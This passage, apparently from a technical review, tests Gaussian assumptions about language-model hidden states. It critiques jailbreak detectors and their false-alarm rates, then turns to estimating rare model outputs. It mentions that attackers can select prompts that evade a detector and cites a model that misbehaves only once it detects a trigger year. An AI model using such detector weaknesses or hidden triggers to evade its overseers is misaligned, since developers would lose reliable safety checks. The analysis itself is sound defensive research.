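Computing the likelihood is possible for most of the rivals. For the mixture of factor analysers it is already the training objective, although Shafran and colleagues used their single-component baseline only for localisation. For a diffusion model of this type, one can follow a vector z₀ along the learned path to its noise vector z₁ and compute

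$$\log p(z_0)=\log\varphi(z_1)+\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot\hat u(z_t,t)\,dt$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and û is the network's prediction. The integral accounts for how the path stretches or compresses space.

A distribution on a sphere, such as the von Mises–Fisher, models only the direction of a vector. Its density can't be meaningfully compared with a Gaussian's unless we add a model of the length. For a d-dimensional vector x = ru, with length r and direction u, the full density is p(u)·p(r | u)/r^(d−1).

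Researchers must also compare the models on the same vectors, from the same layer and the same prompts. The input layer is unsuitable because each vector there is a row of the embedding matrix, so Llama-3-8B has only 128,256 possible vectors. A mixture with one very narrow component for each token could achieve an arbitrarily high likelihood just by memorizing the vocabulary. Repeated prompts can cause a milder form of this problem in deeper layers, so researchers should remove duplicates and keep all tokens from one document on the same side of the train-test split.

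Large mixtures also have an advantage on their own training data. The Bayesian information criterion, a common correction, subtracts ½k log n from the log-likelihood of a model with k parameters and n observations. For the 32,000-component mixture on 100 million Llama vectors, the penalty is about 133 per vector, compared with 0.8 for a single full Gaussian. The criterion assumes independent observations, but tokens from one text are not independent, so a held-out test, which needs no correction, is safer. With only 10,000 prompts, a mixture of that size would have more components than data points.

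The baseline should be a well-estimated Gaussian, with shrinkage if the sample is small, and the rivals should include simple ones. The multivariate t distribution adds a single parameter ν to a Gaussian:

$$p(x)\propto|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\left(1+\frac{D^2}{\nu-2}\right)^{-(\nu+d)/2}$$

where D is again the Mahalanobis distance. It is a scale mixture, so it allows the radius to vary more than a Gaussian does.

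That one parameter could matter more than thousands of components. In 4,096 dimensions, if a shared scale makes the variance differ between inputs with V = 0.05, as in the earlier example, including the scale in the model raises the average log-likelihood by about 48 per vector. Separating two clusters 20 standard deviations apart raised it by only 1.6, because the clusters differ along one direction while the scale affects all 4,096. Real topics probably differ along many directions, so mixtures could gain much more than this. Only a held-out comparison can establish which effect is larger in real hidden states.

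## Natural, harmful and adversarial prompts compared

The prompts people send to chatbots differ in topic, language and format, so their embeddings probably form clusters. A detector that models all harmless prompts with a single Gaussian ignores those clusters. Several jailbreak detectors assume Gaussians of some kind and still rank prompts well, but their false-alarm rates are much less reliable.

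### Clusters in real conversations

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of about a million real conversations each, in dozens of languages. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who released LMSYS-Chat-1M in 2023, computed sentence embeddings for 100,000 of its English prompts and sorted them into 20 clusters. Several clusters were about software and programming, while others covered topics such as travel, business and role play. This kind of algorithm returns as many clusters as the user requests, even from a single Gaussian cloud, so the number of clusters is not in itself evidence against a Gaussian. Language and format are better reasons to expect gaps between groups of embeddings. Few prompts are half English and half Chinese, and a script that sends the same instruction with a thousand different documents probably produces a tight clump of vectors.

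The size of a cluster determines how it distorts the distribution. Suppose a share w of prompts forms a cluster whose centre lies Δ standard deviations from the centre of the rest along some direction, and both groups are normal with standard deviation 1. The excess kurtosis along that direction is

$$\frac{w(1-w)\,\bigl(1-6w(1-w)\bigr)\,\Delta^4}{\bigl(1+w(1-w)\,\Delta^2\bigr)^2}$$

With Δ = 6, a cluster containing 5% of the prompts gives an excess kurtosis of 6.0, and one containing half of them gives −1.6. The sign changes at a share of about 21%, so clusters smaller than this make the distribution look heavy-tailed, and larger ones make it look light-tailed.

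A few large groups, such as English programming questions, make up much of real traffic, so a mixture with unequal weights is a more natural model than a single Gaussian. Thousands of tiny clusters could together look like a single Gaussian, but real traffic is unlikely to be divided that way.

Clusters also affect which prompts a Mahalanobis filter flags. Suppose the prompts in one language lie 20 standard deviations from the rest along a single direction in 4,096 dimensions. If they make up 1% of the sample used to fit the Gaussian, they increase the variance in that direction, and their squared distance from the mean is only about 78 higher than usual, which is less than the standard deviation of 90 for ordinary prompts. If the sample contains no prompts in that language, their squared distance is about 400 higher, or more than four standard deviations. A filter could therefore reject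 harmless prompts because the sample lacked their language.

Curated datasets make this more likely. Researchers often take harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that a language model wrote from 175 human examples. Most of the instructions are short, self-contained and in English, whereas real users paste in documents, switch languages and refer to earlier messages.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailDAM on harmless prompts unlike those it was trained on. JailDAM is a detector that learns to reconstruct harmless inputs and flags any input it reconstructs badly. It was trained on questions about everyday images. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for harmless questions of the same kind and 0.158 for malicious prompts, but 0.166 for harmless questions about medical images.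 Adding the medical questions and some Alpaca instructions to the test lowered the AUROC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores above a random harmless one, from 91% to 71%. JailDAM does not use a Gaussian, but a single Gaussian fitted to the same data could fail in the same way.

### Benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts in one model

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of prompt on a much larger scale than earlier studies. The study recorded the last-token hidden state of 32,507 prompts at each of the 32 layers of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The prompts were 20,000 benign instructions from Alpaca, 8,556 harmful requests from public safety datasets, and 3,951 jailbreak prompts, which aim to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks were all generated from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, using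 seven attack methods.

They mapped the hidden states to two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between points. In most layers, the benign and harmful prompts overlapped. The jailbreaks shifted out of the harmful region into regions of their own. This shift was largest in the early and middle layers, and in the deepest layers the jailbreaks partly overlapped the harmful region again.

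Gao and colleagues also repeated three earlier analyses, first with the original sample size and then with more prompts. The conclusion changed each time.

| Method | Small sample | Result | Larger sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 100 per type | A line separates benign from harmful prompts, and most jailbreaks fall on the benign side | 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful | No line separates them, and half the jailbreaks fall with the harmful prompts |
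| Principal components | 60 per type | Jailbreaks lie close to benign prompts | 500 per type | Jailbreaks lie apart from both other types |
| t-SNE, layer 14 | 60 per type | Jailbreaks lie between the other types | 500 per type | Jailbreaks lie on the harmful side |

This is a good reason to distrust maps of a hundred prompts. But the two analyses with 500 prompts per type differ on where the jailbreaks lie, so sample size is not the only problem. The projection method seems to matter too. For instance, t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

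Their own maps cannot show that benign and harmful prompts are inseparable in the full space. For example, if two Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions have standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart, two points from the same cloud are typically 90.5 apart, and two from different clouds 90.7 apart. A map that preserves distances would hardly distinguish the clouds, yet a flat boundary halfway between the centres would classify 99.9% of the points correctly. Very small samples can instead make groups look separable when they are not. With 200 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

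The jailbreak regions are also hard to interpret. One attack method supplied 1,872 of the 3,951 jailbreaks, and another supplied 110. Each method tends to produce text in its own style, so a separate region may reflect that style as much as anything jailbreaks have in common. The harmful prompts came from several datasets and the benign ones from Alpaca alone, so comparing them mixes differences in source with differences in harmfulness.

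### A defence that clips coordinates

Gao and colleagues explain their results with a "safety boundary", a closed region around the harmful prompts where the model detects harm and refuses. To estimate its size, they moved the hidden states of harmful prompts in random directions and found the distance at which refusals fell fastest. This distance increased with layer depth, which they interpret as the boundary expanding. But hidden states usually get longer in deeper layers, so the same distance is a smaller relative change there. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack.

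Their defence, Activation Boundary Defense, pulls extreme coordinates towards the mean. It replaces a coordinate x with

$$x'=\alpha\tanh\bigl(\beta(x-\mu)\bigr)+\mu$$

where μ is the mean for the layer and α and β are constants. The result always stays within α of the mean. Gao and colleagues say that values near the mean hardly change, but this is true only if αβ is close to 1, since the slope of the function at μ is αβ. The search for good constants started from α = 1 and β = 0.5 in two layers, which halves even small deviations.

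Across four attack methods, Llama-2 resisted an average of 73.5% of attacks without a defence, and Vicuna-7B resisted 12.5%. The defence raised these averages to 98% and 69.5%. The paper's abstract gives an average of over 98%, which fits the Llama-2 results but not the Vicuna results.

The test of whether the clipping defence moves jailbreaks back into the harmful region used a ball containing 80% of the harmful prompts. Less than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside the ball before the defence and all of them did afterwards, a higher share than for the harmful prompts themselves. But if the harmful prompts lie in a thin shell, a vector well inside the ball can be just as unusual as one outside it. The result therefore shows that clipping moves the vectors towards the centre, but not that they end up distributed like harmful prompts.

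### What a divergence below 0.1 means

To justify the shape of this function, Gao and colleagues claim that the coordinates in each layer are approximately normal. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. They compared the benign and harmful hidden states, but not the jailbreaks, with normal distributions of the same mean and standard deviation. They report an average of 0.0575 over the layers and a maximum of 0.0839, and conclude from values "well below 0.1" that the normal approximation is valid. (Their full table of layers reaches 0.0873.)

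The threshold of 0.1 is far too lenient, because both a Laplace and a uniform distribution would pass. A Laplace distribution differs from a normal distribution of equal variance by only 0.0146, and a uniform distribution by only 0.049.

The interpretation also depends on whether the reported numbers are divergences or their square roots. Gao and colleagues call them divergences, but they don't state the formula or the base of the logarithm. The two are easy to confuse because SciPy, a standard Python library, returns the square root from its function for this calculation. The table gives both readings, using natural logarithms.

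| Compared with a normal distribution | Divergence | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace distribution | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| Reported average, if it is a divergence | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| Reported average, if it is a square root | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Largest value in the table of layers, if it is a divergence | 0.087 | 0.30 |
| Largest value in the table of layers, if it is a square root | 0.008 | 0.087 |

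If the numbers are divergences, the average layer is about four times as far from normal as a Laplace distribution, and the claim fails. If they are square roots, every layer is closer to normal than a Laplace distribution, and the claim is reasonable as a rough description. Base-2 logarithms would make the Laplace value 0.021, which doesn't change this conclusion.

Either reading gives little information about how a coordinate varies between prompts, because each layer has only one mean and one standard deviation, apparently calculated by pooling all 4,096 coordinates. A few outlier dimensions could inflate the pooled standard deviation and make the matching normal curve too wide for the other coordinates, which would produce a large divergence even if every coordinate were normal. This might explain why the reported values rise from about 0.003 in the first two layers to almost 0.09 in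 the middle of the network.

The defence probably doesn't need the coordinates to be normally distributed. Gao and colleagues use the normal curve only to argue that the correction should be symmetric and grow faster than the deviation. They then chose the constants and layers by how well the defence worked.

### Detectors that fit Gaussians

Researchers used Gaussians to detect adversarial text before chat models became common. In 2022, Yoo, Kim and colleagues proposed robust density estimation to detect inputs in which someone had replaced words to fool a text classifier. They reduced the dimension of the classifier's features, fitted one Gaussian per class, and flagged inputs with low density. They estimated the covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data so that outliers wouldn't distort it. Detectors for chat models follow much the same steps but usually add a second distribution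 for harmful prompts.

*TrajGuard* fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, after projecting the hidden states from eight selected layers to 64 dimensions. Instead of judging only the prompt, it follows the hidden states while the model writes its answer. At each token it computes

$$r=D_{\text{benign}}-D_{\text{malicious}}$$

where each D is the Mahalanobis distance to one of the Gaussians. It then averages r over layers and recent tokens. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, a language model reads the partial answer and decides whether to stop it. Across twelve types of attack, the average success rate fell from between 52% and 75%, depending on the model, to between 2% and 10%.

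*TrajGuard* finds that jailbreaks are mixed in with benign prompts at the end of the prompt and only later drift towards the malicious region. Gao and colleagues found jailbreaks in separate regions. Both findings can be right, because r depends only on the distances to two centres. A jailbreak in a third region, equally far from both centres, has r = 0, the same as one midway between them. A contrast between two Gaussians therefore can't distinguish a prompt that resembles both classes from one that resembles neither.

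The detector in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* uses more Gaussians because prompts from different sources vary so much. It works on models that take both images and text. A small network reduces the last-token hidden state to 256 dimensions, and the detector then fits a separate Gaussian to each training dataset. A prompt's score is its distance to the nearest benign Gaussian minus its distance to the nearest malicious one.

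The network is trained to produce such clusters, so the hidden states may not form them by themselves. Its loss pulls prompts from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart, and separates the average benign prompt from the average malicious one. Some of the Gaussians also depend heavily on shrinkage, because the smallest training datasets have only 150 and 218 prompts, too few to give an invertible covariance matrix in 256 dimensions.

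The study also tested a version without Gaussians, which compares a prompt's distances to the 50th-nearest benign and 50th-nearest malicious training prompts. The test included a type of attack absent from training, along with prompts from several new datasets. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 20 training runs.

| Model and layer | AUROC, Gaussians | False positives, Gaussians | AUROC, neighbours | False positives, neighbours |
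|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, layer 16 | 98.6% ± 0.1 | 15.2% ± 5.2 | 97.7% ± 0.9 | 10.1% ± 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 22 | 98.1% ± 0.6 | 24.2% ± 4.9 | 96.1% ± 1.8 | 18.7% ± 5.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, layer 21 | 96.2% ± 0.6 | 17.0% ± 2.7 | 92.6% ± 4.1 | 15.5% ± 4.1 |

The Gaussian version ranks prompts slightly better on all three models, but the neighbour version has fewer false positives. Because the neighbour version does nearly as well without assuming any shape, the results provide little support for a Gaussian shape.

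The number of Gaussians also made little difference. In a side experiment on LLaVA, eight benign clusters and one malicious cluster gave 92.2% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for one cluster per dataset. This fits the idea that benign prompts are more varied, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last token mattered much more, lowering the Gaussian version's AUROC to 73.8%.

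Text-to-image models show similar differences between types of prompt. In *SafeGuider* (2025), Qi, Tang and colleagues found that the final token's embedding in Stable Diffusion's text encoder has clearly different distributions for benign and adversarial prompts. They trained a classifier on that embedding, a method that does not require either distribution to be Gaussian.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also separate jailbreaks from benign prompts without assuming a Gaussian. They arrange the hidden states in a three-way array, indexed by prompt, token position and coordinate, and approximate it as

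$$\mathcal X\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r$$

Each term is a product of three vectors, one for each index, so every prompt gets R numbers, which are its entries in the vectors a₁ to a_R. A classifier uses those numbers to detect jailbreaks. The two types of prompt form clear clusters on a t-SNE map, although such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

### Why good ranking does not confirm a Gaussian

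Two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ show what these detectors need. The difference between the squared distances is

$$D_{\text{benign}}^2-D_{\text{malicious}}^2=2\,(\mu_m-\mu_b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x+\text{constant}$$

where μ_b and μ_m are the two means. The quadratic terms cancel, so the score is just a projection of x onto one direction. If the means are far apart along that direction, the score ranks most malicious prompts above most benign ones, whatever the shape of the two clouds.

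Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means 3.11 apart. The AUROC is then 98.6%, the same as for the Gaussian detector on LLaVA. If the scores instead follow Laplace distributions with the same means and variances, the AUROC is 98.0%. That difference would be hard to notice in an experiment, but a threshold computed by assuming normal scores produces too many false alarms, especially when the target false-alarm rate is low.

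| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual rate with Laplace scores |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.63% |
| 0.01% | 0.26% |

At the lowest intended false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 26 times as high. The errors were much larger for the whitened CLIP embeddings, because the entire distribution of their radii was wrong.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a strict threshold either. Suppose 1.4% of benign prompts score above every attack and the rest score below every attack. The AUROC is again 98.6%, but a threshold that flags only 1% of benign prompts catches no attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* argues that values near 99% mean the detector still catches most attacks when it allows very few false alarms. The actual detector is probably much better than the one in this example, but the AUROC alone cannot show that.

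Its results also show that a detector can rank prompts well and still have a badly placed threshold. For LLaVA, the AUROC varied by only 0.1 percentage points between runs, while the false-positive rate varied by 5.2. The clearest case is the Gaussian version on InternVL without the learned projection, which had an AUROC of 81.0%, so its scores were informative, but an accuracy of only 50.6%. Its F1 score of 66.9 is almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every prompt in a balanced test. The threshold was set on the training datasets and was far too low for the new ones.

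*TrajGuard* sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign examples instead of computing it from the Gaussian, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms. Even so, removing the language model that checks the alarms raised the false-positive rate on a benign test set by 18.4 percentage points. The set combined Alpaca with XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. In the full system, the detector called the checking model 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt and 0.47 times per XSTest prompt. An empirical threshold doesn't require the scores to have a Gaussian tail, but it is only valid for prompts like those used to set it.

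There is also a problem with the claim that these scores are optimal. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a given false-alarm rate ranks inputs by the ratio of their densities under the two classes. For two Gaussians, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$\tfrac12\left(D_{\text{benign}}^2-D_{\text{malicious}}^2\right)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_b|}{|\Sigma_m|}$$

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* describes its score as monotonically related to the log density ratio. But the score is a difference of distances, while the log ratio uses squared distances and includes the determinants, which differ between datasets. Even with equal determinants, the two can rank prompts in opposite orders. A prompt with distances of 20 and 18 has a score of 2 and a log ratio of 38, while a prompt with distances of 5 and 2 has a higher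 score of 3 but a log ratio of only 10.5. The score can still work well in practice, but its success isn't evidence that the detector has estimated the densities correctly.

### Attackers choose their prompts

Adversarial prompts have no fixed distribution, because attackers choose them, often in response to existing defences. A Gaussian fitted to a collection of known jailbreaks describes only those jailbreaks, not future attacks. If Gao and colleagues had used the same seven attack methods in different proportions, their jailbreaks would have had a different mean and covariance.

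A company can estimate its false-alarm rate from recent harmless traffic if the sample is large enough and the traffic changes slowly. Low rates need large samples, since a threshold set for a 0.1% rate on 10,000 harmless prompts depends on only about ten of them. The share of future attacks that a detector will miss is much harder to estimate, because no sample of past attacks represents them. An attacker who can test prompts against the detector will keep those with low scores, which makes the fitted probability of a low score irrelevant. *TrajGuard* acknowledges that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could in theory evade it.

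A detector can miss a type of attack that differs from its training data, even if nobody designed the attack to evade it. Both versions of contrastive scoring failed on conversations that become harmful gradually over several messages. After the researchers added five to ten such conversations to the training data, detection improved greatly, with little or no loss of performance on the original datasets.

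## Estimating rare outputs from a fitted Gaussian

A poorly fitting Gaussian can still work for a jailbreak detector that only ranks prompts, but some safety questions need an actual probability from the tail. For example, a developer may want to know how often a random prompt makes a model produce one particular token. If the chance is one in a billion, a test of 65,536 prompts will almost certainly find no case, and counting will give an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to improve on counting by extrapolating from the model's activations. They want to estimate such small probabilities because a shift in the kind of prompts a model receives can make a rare output much more common.

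In their version of the problem, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The quantity to estimate is

$$q_t=P_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[M(x)=t\right]$$

where 𝒟 is a known distribution of prompts, M(x) is the model's output for prompt x, and t is the target token.

### Five standard deviations out

A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.3 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁵, and by 6.0 with probability 10⁻⁹. The largest of 65,536 normal draws is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. The sample therefore contains almost no data that far from the mean, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

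Assuming a Gaussian can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare output. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3 in 10 million. Under a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, it is 1.15 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about 400 times as high, even though the t distribution's excess kurtosis is only 1.

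Even a departure from normality too small for most tests to detect can distort the estimate. A Student t distribution with 44 degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of only 0.15, but its probability beyond five standard deviations is about 11 times the normal value. Underestimating the standard deviation by a tenth has a similar effect, making the estimated probability too low by a factor of about ten or more. Gaussian cut-offs for CLIP embeddings failed badly at intended rates of 1%, and the rates estimated here are at least a thousand times lower.

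### A normal curve for the gap

Wu and Hilton's simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, reduces the problem to one number per prompt. It subtracts the largest logit from the target token's logit. This gap is negative when another token wins and reaches zero when the target wins. The method measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap over a sample of prompts and treats the gap as normal, so the chance that it reaches zero is

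$$P(\text{gap}\ge 0)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative curve. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is Φ(−5), the normal value in the example above.

This method would make errors even if the activations were exactly Gaussian. Each logit would be normal because it is a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates, but the largest of 48,262 normal logits generally would not be. So a bad estimate alone would not refute a Gaussian model of the vectors.

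### Recombining parts of different prompts

Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the whole final vector, taken just before the unembedding matrix. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and whiten the n final vectors.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and let θ be its direction. Under a Gaussian, this is the most probable vector that gives the target.
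3. Split each whitened vector z into a part a along θ and a remainder b perpendicular to it.
4. Combine the first part from every prompt with the remainder from every prompt, and report the share of the n² combinations that would make the model output the target.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, enough to estimate probabilities near one in a billion. The computation is still quick because the logits are linear in the vector, so for any given remainder, the values of a that produce the target form an interval. The method sorts the values of a once and counts those inside each interval.

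No step fits a normal curve to either part. The method keeps the observed distribution of each one, including any heavy tail, and assumes only that they are independent. Whitening does not guarantee this. It gives z the identity covariance, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\theta\cdot z,\;b)=\mathbb E\big[(\theta\cdot z)\,z\big]-\mathbb E\big[(\theta\cdot z)^2\big]\,\theta=\theta-\theta=0$$

and the parts are uncorrelated. If z is also jointly Gaussian, its density is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2), which equals exp(−(θ·z)²/2) times exp(−|b|²/2). The density is a product of one factor for each part, so the parts are independent.

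A non-Gaussian vector can have independent parts along some directions, but not along all of them. If the parts were independent for every θ, then the coordinates z₁ and z₂ would be independent, and so would z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. By a theorem of Bernstein, z₁ and z₂ must then be normal, and the same argument applies to every pair of coordinates. Because the method chooses a new direction for each target token, trusting it for every target is nearly the same as assuming the vector is jointly Gaussian.

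### First results

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers and 512-dimensional vectors. They used eight distributions of prompts, including hexadecimal characters, English words and Spanish text, and drew each token independently. They ran each model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, to get reference probabilities, but limited each estimation method to 65,536. The target outputs had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

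The two activation methods were compared with importance sampling, which draws prompts from an altered distribution where the target token is more common. To correct for the change, each prompt that produces the target is weighted by its original probability divided by its altered one. One version, ITGIS, uses gradients to choose tokens that make the target more likely, and the other, MHIS, explores prompts with a random walk.

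Importance sampling outperformed the activation methods, and both outperformed plain sampling. More samples helped Quadratic Logit Decomposition only up to a point, and Wu and Hilton attributed this limit to the independence assumption. That explanation makes sense, since more samples reduce the noise in the estimate but don't make the assumption true.

A method that does not search for prompts could still be useful, because a search might never find a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods that look inside the model are more promising. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also discusses methods that do not rely on testing concrete inputs.

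### Scoring without the answers

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the experiment with the same models and prompt distributions but a different way of scoring. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

$$\frac qp-\log\frac qp-1$$

This is infinite when p = 0, and importance sampling often returns exactly zero because it finds no prompt that gives the target. To avoid infinite values, Wu and Hilton transformed each method's estimates from x to axᶜ + b before scoring them, using constants chosen with the help of the reference probabilities, which a developer with a real model would not have. The transformation also hides systematic bias, since a method that always overestimated by a factor of 500 would get a perfect score with a = 1/500, b = 0 and c = 1.

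Parulekar and Liu removed the transformation and used a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

Here ε is a tiny constant, and each target's weight makes the same relative error add about the same loss at every rarity. Setting α = 1.5 penalises overestimates and underestimates almost equally, and an error of a factor of 1,000 in either direction gives a loss of about 59. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss again, which is about 6 for the same overestimate and about 992 for the same underestimate.

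They also corrected a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results, and added a new activation method, GA-AMLS. They did not retest Gaussian Logit Difference. The table gives the average loss over the eight prompt distributions.

| Model and loss | MHIS | ITGIS | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, nearly symmetric | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
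| 2 layers, nearly symmetric | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, nearly symmetric | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, underestimates cost more | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, underestimates cost more | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, underestimates cost more | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS is best under the nearly symmetric loss, although the two-layer result is close to a tie. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is best when the loss penalizes underestimates more, because most of its errors are overestimates. Importance sampling comes last in every row, which reverses the earlier ranking. However, its exact scores depend on ε, which sets the penalty for a zero estimate, and Parulekar and Liu found that they fall steeply as ε increases.

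### How large the bias was

The losses show roughly how far Quadratic Logit Decomposition's estimates were from the true probabilities. For the Itakura–Saito loss, where p is the estimate and q is the true probability, the average of log(p/q) equals the average loss plus 1, minus the average of q/p. If nearly all estimates are too high, q/p is small and the typical overestimate is a factor of about exp(loss + 1). On the one-layer model, seven of the eight prompt distributions had losses between 3.79 and 6.15, which correspond to factors of roughly 120 to 1,300. The hexadecimal prompts had a loss of 27, probably because of a few severe underestimates.

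The bias was worse for rarer tokens. Parulekar and Liu also published the nearly symmetric loss broken down by token rarity, and the next table converts each value into the single error factor that would produce it. This conversion gives extra weight to large errors and doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Their plots, however, show mostly overestimates.

| True probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
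|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5,100 | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| 4.7 to 12 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 12 to 47 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,500 | 740 | 590 |
| 4.7 to 47 × 10⁻⁸ | 360 | 400 | 350 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ and above | 83 | 87 | 46 |

Noise in the reference probabilities cannot explain errors this large. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, the reference comes from about four successes in 4.3 billion prompts, but its standard error is only 48%.

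Parulekar and Liu link the bias to heavy tails and outlier dimensions that survive whitening. These can't be the whole explanation, because the method keeps the observed tails of both parts. Apart from sampling noise, its only error comes from dependence between the parts. A scale factor shared by the whole vector, like the one found in CLIP embeddings, would make both parts large for the same prompts. Recombining the parts at random would break up those pairs and usually make the estimate too low.

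Overestimates suggest the opposite dependence, in which prompts that favour the target in one part tend not to favour it in the other. Suppose each part is c for 0.5% of prompts, −c for another 0.5% and zero otherwise, and the two are never nonzero together. They are uncorrelated, so whitening does not remove this dependence. If the target requires both parts to equal c, its true probability is zero, but recombination gives an estimate of 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. Hidden states could behave like this if each part mostly reflected a different final token, since a prompt has only one.

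The benchmark also uses prompts made of independently drawn tokens and models with at most four layers, so the bias may be much larger or smaller for natural prompts and modern models.

### Replacing independence with a chosen distribution

GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting) breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 whitened activations from real prompts and computes the target's gap for each. It keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies with many small random steps that follow a chosen distribution. It rejects any step that would take a vector's gap below the current cut-off. The process repeats until the target ranks first, and the estimate is the product of the fractions kept. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

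The chosen distribution treats the whitened coordinates as independent, each following a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the method still assumes independence, but the assumption is explicit in the distribution, which someone can replace.

They compared Gaussian and Student's t tails on the two-layer model, using 12 target tokens from each of three prompt distributions. On hexadecimal prompts, the Gaussian gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the 12 tokens. With Student's t tails, that number fell to six at 10 degrees of freedom, one at 5 and none at 3. The choice of tail made much less difference for the other two distributions, one of English words and one of prompts that end in a colon.

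The hexadecimal result may be due to extra variance rather than heavy tails. A Student t with ν degrees of freedom and scale 1, as in the published algorithm, has variance ν/(ν − 2). With 5 degrees of freedom that is 1.67, whereas real whitened coordinates have variance 1. A normal distribution with variance 1.67 puts about 190 times as much probability beyond 5 as a standard normal does. Heavy tails in independent coordinates also tend to average out in a direction that mixes many of them, while the extra variance remains. Separating the two effects would require a comparison using Student t distributions rescaled to variance 1.

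GA-AMLS was most useful for very rare tokens. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lower symmetric loss on the two-layer and four-layer models. It is also much faster, taking 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model compared with 408 seconds for GA-AMLS.

### Fitting only the tail

Another option is to extrapolate from the largest values and ignore the rest of the distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for a different kind of rare event, in which the model's output is random even for a fixed query. Each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows a given behaviour. The goal was to forecast the highest values of p among up to 90,000 queries after testing only 100 to 1,000.

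They convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. They then assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign for b.) In terms of the probability itself,

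$$-\log p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since a is negative, −log pₙ shrinks as a power of n. If a = −5 and the most dangerous query in 1,000 has p = 0.0001, the forecast p for the most dangerous query is about 0.003 in 10,000 queries and 0.026 in 100,000.

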